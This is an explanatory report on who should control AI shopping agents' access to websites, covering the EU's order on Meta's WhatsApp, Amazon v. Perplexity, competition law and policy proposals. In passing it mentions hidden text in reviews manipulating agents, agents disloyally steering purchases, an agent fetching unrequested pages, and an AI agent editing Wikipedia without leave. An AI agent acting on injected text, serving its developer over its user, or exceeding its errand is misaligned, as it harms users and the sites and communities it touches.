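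Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could message AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke, just as they could message a travel agent, according to Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. In October 2025, Meta had changed its terms for businesses to exclude companies whose main service on WhatsApp was AI, but it kept its own assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp.

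Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to WhatsApp (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta had five working days to bring back the terms that applied before 15 October 2025 (Digital Watch, *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*). The Commission had issued such a temporary order only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*).

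The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarizes the Commission's response to Meta's arguments. Meta contended that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that the technical strain of AI assistants justified excluding them. The Commission rejected both arguments. It also rejected a later offer to admit the assistants for a fee, because the fees didn't restore meaningful access. A fee can therefore amount to a refusal, which is what financial technology companies fear about bank fees. The order lasts until the investigation ends, up to a maximum of three years, and the Commission hasn't yet made a final finding that Meta broke the law.

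### Could Amazon have to admit shopping agents?

Amazon has a motive to keep other companies' agents out. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and it says its own shopping assistant, Rufus, generated nearly $12 billion in additional annualized sales (PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*). Perplexity told the appeals court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's ads. It also argued that Amazon had shown no lost sales or dissatisfied customers in the eight months that Comet operated freely.

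Amazon is also less strict about agents on other companies' stores than on its own. Since April 2025 it has been testing Buy for Me, in which Amazon's agent orders products from other brands' websites. In January 2026 some small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them. Amazon answered that shops could opt out, though it expects developers to get permission before sending agents to Amazon.

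A mixed motive doesn't make a refusal illegal. Amazon also objects to companies holding its customers' passwords, and it says it wants shoppers to see the recommendations and delivery options it has designed for them. It told the court that it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's automated traffic. That cost is real, though it's related to Amazon's advertising business, since advertisers don't want to pay for views by software. A competition authority would probably ask whether Amazon could protect its customers without a complete ban, for example by admitting agents that identify themselves and use a login method that never reveals the password.

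In Europe, the result would depend on which legal test applied. Under *Bronner*, a 1998 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, a refusal to share a facility is abusive only if, among other things, rivals can't do without it. In February 2025 the same court relaxed this requirement for platforms that a dominant company has built for others to use. Google had refused to make an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that such a refusal can be abusive even if the app could survive without access, unless access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible.

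WhatsApp fits the newer test well because Meta had built an interface for outside businesses and the assistants had already used it under their own names. Amazon could argue for the stricter test because it built its store for sellers and shoppers and has never opened it to outside shopping agents. An agent developer would then have to explain why it can't compete without access to Amazon when it can send users to Walmart.

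The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers, without requiring a regulator to prove that each refusal harmed competition. The act covers Amazon's marketplace, so Amazon must give users, and companies they authorize, free and continuous access to the data the users generate there. With the user's permission, the developer of a shopping agent could find out which kettle the user bought last time without having the user's password. The right doesn't cover placing orders, so the agent would still have to take the user to the checkout.

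Agent developers have less hope under American law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court emphasized that even a monopolist can generally choose whom to deal with. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, apparently giving up sales to hurt its rival. Amazon also gives up some sales when it turns away an agent that is ready to buy. But unlike the ski company, it never had an arrangement with the rivals it refuses, Perplexity and Meta, to admit their shopping agents, and it can cite security as a reason for refusing them.

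None of the recent government lawsuits against Amazon is about who decides what AI agents may do on a website. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) and 22 states accused the company of secretly inflating prices through its advertising system. A New Jersey antitrust suit reported by Retail Insight Network is about delivery drivers' working conditions and pay. The closest American claim is SerpApi's antitrust counterclaim against Reddit, but SerpApi is a company that sells search results, not an agent acting for a customer.

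### Would the banking model work elsewhere?

The United Kingdom and Australia have passed laws that could let AI agents act for customers. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers require businesses in a chosen sector to share customers' data with authorized companies, and to let those companies take actions for the customer. Australia amended its Consumer Data Right in 2024 to allow something similar. Both laws need further rules for each sector before an agent could use them. In the United States, official work in 2026 has started with identifying agents. In February, a cybersecurity center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organizations might identify AI agents and control what they can do, but the paper gives agents no right to enter websites.

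The banking model depends on conditions that most websites don't meet. A regulator examines each company before it can connect, while anyone can write a browser agent in an afternoon. Licensing agents would exclude many careless developers, but it would also exclude most open-source projects, which often have no company behind them to insure. Bank accounts also work much the same way everywhere. An interface that can report a balance and start a payment covers most of what a customer needs, whereas shopping for a kettle involves reviews, warranties, delivery times and returns. The new commerce protocols standardize the checkout, but few merchants have adopted them.

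Customers also have a stronger claim against a bank than against a shop. The money in the account is theirs, and moving it to another bank takes effort. Someone whose agent can't use a kettle shop's website has lost very little. Customers with unused airline credit or ten years of order history on a marketplace are somewhere in between.

Other parts of the model would be easier to copy. Any shop can ask the customer to approve a particular amount and seller, and payment networks are already building tools for this. Lawmakers could also separate permission to read from permission to pay, as PSD2 does, and surveys suggest customers would welcome this. PYMNTS found that 70% of consumers were open to using AI agents for shopping, but only 35% would let an agent access their saved payment details.

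Liability would be harder to settle for AI agents. A bank can refund a customer and recover the money from a licensed, insured company. But a shop that receives an unwanted order for ten kettles may not know which developer's agent placed it, and developers currently make users responsible for mistakes. If a law forced the shop to accept agents without addressing these problems, the shop and the customer would have to argue over who pays for return shipping.

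Lawmakers could also spare small businesses the cost of building interfaces. PSD2 has no exemption for small banks, but the 2024 American rule exempted banks with less than $850 million in assets. The DMA applies only to companies with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU or a comparably strong position. A law on shopping agents with similar thresholds would cover Amazon but still let the kettle shop refuse agents.

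## Which arguments give the site, the user or the developer the final say?

Outside banking, ticket sales and a few very large platforms, the law mostly leaves open whether a site should admit a customer's agent, so the parties have argued about what the rule should be in letters, blog posts and court briefs. Most of these documents come from the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, and an argument that suits a store of Amazon's size doesn't always suit a small shop.

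### What the site stands to lose

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, says Amazon spent billions of dollars on a store that helps customers choose by reviews, price, delivery speed and their own history. Kaba warned that Comet might miss the best price or delivery method. For example, it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery the customer was already expecting, which can mean faster delivery and fewer shipments. He also complained about the cost of tracing and blocking Comet.

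Most of the shopping losses described in the letter fall on the customer, who can judge whether they matter. Someone whose kettle arrives two days late because the agent ignored a delivery option can stop using the agent. The extra shipment costs Amazon money, but Amazon could charge for it. In remarks quoted by Retail Dive, Amazon also said that agents often get prices and delivery estimates wrong. That is a fair complaint about assistants that list products from old data, but an agent on Amazon's own page reads the same price the customer sees.

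Kaba's point about returns is better. When Perplexity placed orders through accounts it managed itself, customers could have trouble sending products back. Comet avoids this by using the customer's own account, but the shop may still have to deal with an agent that orders ten kettles instead of one. The shop could ask for confirmation of unusual quantities or charge for return postage. A customer who types 10 by mistake causes the same expense, so the risk of mistaken orders doesn't justify banning agents.

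Agents can also strain servers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues for wide access for users' agents, but it also reports that, according to platforms, an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. At the ratio of agents to people that Microsoft Clarity measured in November, that would add less than 2% to a shop's traffic. A small site that agents visit often could see a much larger increase. In both cases, load is a reason to limit how many requests an agent may send, but not to refuse an agent that stays within the limit.

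### Does owning the server settle it?

The shop can also make a simpler argument, which needs no evidence of harm: it owns the servers, so it decides who uses them.

The argument from owning the server works well for requests, since every page the agent asks for uses the shop's equipment, but badly for what happens after the page is delivered. Once the kettle page reaches the customer's laptop, the server's work is done, whether a person, a translation program or an AI model reads the page. Pattison and colleagues point out that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also come between a site and its reader. If owning a server gave the shop control over its customers' software, the shop could insist that everyone use the same browser.

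Placing an order is different because it changes the shop's records and commits the shop to sending a kettle. A shop may decline orders for almost any reason. But an order for one kettle at full price is the same whether the customer or the agent places it, so a shop that accepts it only from the customer is objecting to the customer's choice of tool. Ownership gives the shop the power to do that, but doesn't show that the customer should have no say.

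### The restaurant that doesn't want to be on the app

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and to the online travel agencies that book with airlines. A restaurant has a good reason to want a veto over an app that takes orders in its own name, because a diner whose food arrives cold may well blame the restaurant, even though it didn't choose the courier.

The comparison fits the orders that Perplexity placed through its own accounts. It also fits Amazon's Buy for Me, which grew from 65,000 products to more than half a million, as PPC Land reports. According to Perplexity's appeal brief, Amazon listed Perplexity's merchandise.

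Comet is closer to an assistant the diner sends to collect a takeaway. The order is in the diner's name, the diner pays the restaurant directly, and few restaurants would care who picks it up. Amazon therefore has a strong claim against companies that resell its service and a weaker one against a tool its own customer uses.

### Sites that live from attention

A shop earns money when an agent buys a kettle from it, but a site that reviews kettles may earn nothing when an agent reads the review, tells its user which model won and buys it elsewhere. According to Cloudflare, as quoted by Contrary Research, Google used to copy such sites' pages for search and send them visitors, who brought in money through advertising or subscriptions. An agent may use a page without sending the site any visitors.

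This helps explain why publishers backed Amazon in a lawsuit about shopping. PPC Land (2026) reported that Digital Content Next, a trade group that says its members reach 259 million people a month, filed a brief for Amazon. The News/Media Alliance also filed one, arguing that users can't "pass along" their access to password-protected pages to a third party that the site has told to stay out.

Pattison and colleagues suspect that protecting advertising revenue isn't a legitimate reason to block agents, since users may lawfully block ads. But a user's right to block ads doesn't oblige a publisher to serve them the page, and some publishers do turn away readers with ad blockers. They also find complaints about lost advertising unconvincing when they come from large platforms, which are accused of reusing publishers' work themselves, but that criticism doesn't apply to a kettle reviewer who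 has never reused anyone's work.

As a practical solution, the paper proposes paying publishers. Agents could judge whether each page is worth a small fee, which people find too tedious to do, and publishers can license their work to AI companies, as News Corp did with OpenAI in a deal worth over $250 million. AI companies are unlikely to offer the kettle reviewer a licensing deal, so a small publisher like that depends on per-page payments, which are still rare. Until those payments work, a small publisher has a better reason to refuse agents than Amazon does.

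### The case for the user

In November 2025 Perplexity wrote that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. Perplexity was defending its own product, but its argument is a good one. The account, the money and the decision to buy all belong to the customer, and rich people have always been able to pay someone to shop for them.

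Like Bandara and colleagues, Pattison and colleagues would ordinarily give an agent the access its user has. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, so that blocking the surrogate means blocking the patient. The comparison is a little too strong for most shopping, because most shoppers can buy things without an agent, while the patient depends on the surrogate.

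The argument for giving the user the final say is much stronger for people who can't use the site unaided. Suppose a blind customer's screen reader can't identify the buttons in a shop's checkout because they have no labels. An agent that works from a picture of the page may still be able to place the order. A ban on agents may prevent this customer from buying, while other customers lose only some convenience. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which Mozilla joined, warned that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law would let websites forbid screen readers, password managers and other accessibility tools. The brief gives no figures on how many disabled people use AI agents, so the size of this problem is unknown.

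The shop could exempt disabled customers from its ban, but then they would have to tell every shop about their disability. They wouldn't have to do so if shops had to admit any customer's agent. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required online shops in the EU, apart from very small ones, to be accessible. The Act doesn't mention AI agents, and it is untested whether a shop may block an agent that a disabled customer relies on.

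The history of the browser also supports giving users the final say. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla engineer, cites the World Wide Web Consortium's design principles, which tell designers of web standards to "always put user needs above all". On this view, a browser works for its user, who may enlarge the text, translate it or hide the ads, and an agent is another way to do so. These are browser makers' principles, which shops never voted on. The essay argues that sites accept them by choosing the web, in return for reaching anyone with a browser without having to follow an app store's rules.

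EFF also makes an argument about prices, citing a 2021 law review article's estimate that airlines' success in undermining fare-comparison services cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year. The market for kettles differs from the market for flights, and a single shop that turns away comparison agents costs buyers very little. But if most shops did so, nobody's agent could find the cheapest kettle, and each shop would have less reason to cut its price.

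### Costs the user can't consent to

The main weakness in the argument for giving the user the final say is that an agent can create risks for the shop and its other customers, which the user can't accept on their behalf. The user can accept only their own risks, such as the agent buying the wrong kettle.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models the problem as a choice about who controls automated use of an account. If the site does, it can wait until a developer has spent money on making an agent work there, then block the agent or demand a share of the profits. Developers who expect this, which economists call a hold-up, spend less. If the user has control, the hold-up shrinks, but the developer ignores harm to others. Suppose a safety check costs the developer $1 per order and prevents $3 of expected harm, of which $2.50 would fall on shops and other customers. The developer leaves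 the check out because it would save the developer only 50 cents, less than the check costs.

The hold-up argument applies mostly to large platforms. No developer builds an agent specially for one kettle shop, so the shop doesn't have that leverage. The harm to others can happen on a site of any size, but it depends on the task. Comparing kettles and buying one affects hardly anyone else, but writing a review affects other people, and so does buying up discounted kettles that the shop limits to one per customer.

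Pattison and colleagues describe a mild case from March 2026, when TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing Wikipedia articles and writing new ones. Volunteers quickly noticed, the agent said it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. One such agent is a nuisance, but hundreds could use up all the volunteers' time, and the person who sent the agent had no right to give that time away.

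### When the user's choice becomes the developer's

Developers usually argue that their users should have the final say, as Perplexity does, rather than claiming it for themselves. But there is also an argument for giving it to developers, because only they can change how an agent behaves on every site at once.

Letting users overrule a site may in practice give the developer the final say. McCarthy, who supports Perplexity on the law, writes that some online stores face an "existential threat" if people shop through AI companies' platforms. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) adds that agents can free users from a platform's ranking but then replace it with their own. It concludes that neither side "should be presumed" to represent users. This is a practical worry because two companies send about nine in ten agent requests.

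*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes agents that are loyal to the user and make it easier to switch services. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) suggests that agents could make switching easier by connecting services through their ordinary web pages, even if the companies refuse to cooperate. But it also warns of security holes and of users becoming locked in to the agent itself. Users can't easily check whether an agent is loyal. If it picks a $48 kettle over an equally good one for $41, the user may never learn about the cheaper one.

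So the argument from the user's rights, like Kerr's test for the anti-hacking law, supports the developer only while the agent is doing what the user asked.

### Browser, personal shopper, borrowed key, trespasser

Much of the debate takes the form of analogies, and each side picks the one that gives it the answer it wants.

In April 2026 Perplexity told the appeals court that its agent acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). The comparison is accurate in that the user chose the software and, for Comet, the user's computer sends the requests. It also makes Comet's use of Chrome's name look less suspicious, because Educated Guesswork notes that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave often do the same to avoid bad treatment by sites that don't recognize them. The comparison fails when the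 agent has to use judgment, since an ordinary browser doesn't decide which kettle is best and can't be manipulated into buying something else by a sentence hidden in a product review. Educated Guesswork also concedes that a developer could use the browser on a customer's machine to fetch pages the customer never asked for.

Outside court, Perplexity prefers to compare its agent to a personal shopper. In a post quoted by TipRanks, it says software used to be "like a wrench in the hands of the user" and is now becoming an assistant or an employee. This comparison accounts for the agent's judgment, which the browser comparison leaves out, and it implies useful duties, since an employee should be loyal and stick to the errand. But it helps Perplexity less than the company seems to think. A personal shopper is expected to say whom they work for when asked, and a shop may ask them to leave. IAPP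 adds that an employer answers for an employee's conduct, so the customer would be responsible for the agent's mistakes. The analogy also doesn't account for scale, since no human shopper visits ten thousand shops at once.

The publishers' argument about passing along access treats a login as a key. Whether people may lend a key depends on what it opens. A tenant can usually give one to a cleaner without asking the landlord, but a gym member can't lend a membership card to a friend. As Pattison and colleagues explain well, the friend would otherwise have paid, while an agent would never have been a customer. On that reasoning, a subscriber's agent may read the subscriber's newspaper. The analogy counts against the agent if its developer keeps the article and uses it to answer other people, which is more like copying the key. An account at the kettle shop is like the tenant's flat in that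 it holds the customer's own address and past orders, but the shop still owns the site, as the landlord owns the building.

In a letter, Kaba accuses Perplexity of using Comet to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's store, which casts the agent as a trespasser. Unlike the friendlier analogies, this one includes the owner's clear refusal and the effort to get around it. It fits a criminal who tries out stolen passwords, but not a visitor whom an account holder has sent to buy something the shop sells. It also assumes that the customer's invitation doesn't count, which is what the two sides disagree about.

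### Research that no site would approve

Journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study large platforms aren't customers, but they are among the people with the most to lose from a site's veto. They are the subject of ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. EFF's brief gives two examples of such research. ProPublica used a program that simulated a shopper without Amazon's paid membership and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Another team sent inquiries to Airbnb hosts under different names and found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names.

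A company has an obvious reason to refuse studies like these. The ACLU cites a survey of 167 researchers, reported by Reuters in 2023, in which more than 100 studies of the social network X had been canceled, stalled or changed direction. Over half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them.

The ACLU mainly argues that a tool acting with a user's consent "stands in the user's shoes". This covers volunteers who let researchers see their Facebook feeds, but not the Airbnb study, which used made-up guests. Such research has to be justified instead by the public benefit of knowing what platforms do. The Knight Institute has proposed that Congress protect research that is in the public interest and respects privacy. That seems better than stretching the user's rights to cover such research.

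Requiring agents to identify themselves also conflicts with some research. Suppose a journalist suspects that the kettle shop charges more to people with expensive phones, and sends agents posing as different customers. If each agent announces that it works for a newspaper, the shop can show them all the same price. The rule would need an exception for such research, which scrapers could also try to claim.

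### Sharing the decision

Eric Goldman doubts that any of these arguments is decisive. In his comments on McCarthy's post, he writes that there are only "significant and potentially problematic policy tradeoffs".

Pattison and colleagues would let a site restrict agents only if the restriction serves a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud, does so in the least restrictive way available, and does more good than harm. Suppose the kettle shop bars all agents from its login page because thieves test stolen passwords there. The ban serves a legitimate aim, but it probably isn't the least restrictive option if the shop could send a code to the customer's phone instead. If the shop's software can't do that, the ban might be the least restrictive option available.

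The paper accepts that a support group may keep its forum for humans, but it counts protecting a company's own agent from competition as a bad reason to exclude other agents. Its principle applies to private parties that have power over what others may lawfully do, such as Amazon or a bank. It hardly applies to a kettle shop with a hundred competitors, and no regulator could review every small shop's reasons.

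They consider disclosure the easiest place to start. Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission might treat it as deceptive for a company to sell subscriptions while secretly blocking or slowing subscribers' agents. They also mention a bill close to their own proposal, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft in June 2026.

Zhang and Xu would add certification. An agent that met a published standard could use a site, and the site couldn't refuse it merely for being automated. Any other agent would need the site's permission. The standard would be stricter for agents that make payments than for those that only compare prices. Their simulations favor this arrangement, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the results don't show how large the benefit would be in practice.

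Choosing who certifies agents reopens the question of who should have the final say. A platform knows its own systems best but may fail its rivals' agents on purpose, and a government agency may update its standards too slowly. Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public oversight where the platform competes with agent developers. But audits cost money, and the developers most able to pay for them already dominate agent traffic.

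### Where the parties already agree

The parties agree more about how agents should behave than their public statements suggest. Amazon demands that agents identify themselves. Pattison and colleagues, who want Amazon to admit agents, would require this by law, though the user could stay anonymous wherever a person can visit anonymously. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*, reports that even Perplexity has claimed its agents are "much more transparent and limited" than Amazon's own. The remaining dispute is whether a site may refuse an agent that has identified itself.

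They also agree that an agent should stick to its user's task. Pattison and colleagues would consider an agent that collected training data along the way to be doing wrong. Perplexity (2025) wrote in reply to Cloudflare that its assistant fetches only what a request needs and that it doesn't train models on those pages.

Nobody argues that a user's permission entitles an agent to overload a server. Pattison and colleagues accept server load as a reason for restrictions, and Zhang and Xu would require certified agents to obey limits on how often they send requests and retry failed ones. Neither paper proposes specific limits, and a request rate that Amazon could easily handle might still be too high for a small shop on cheap hosting.
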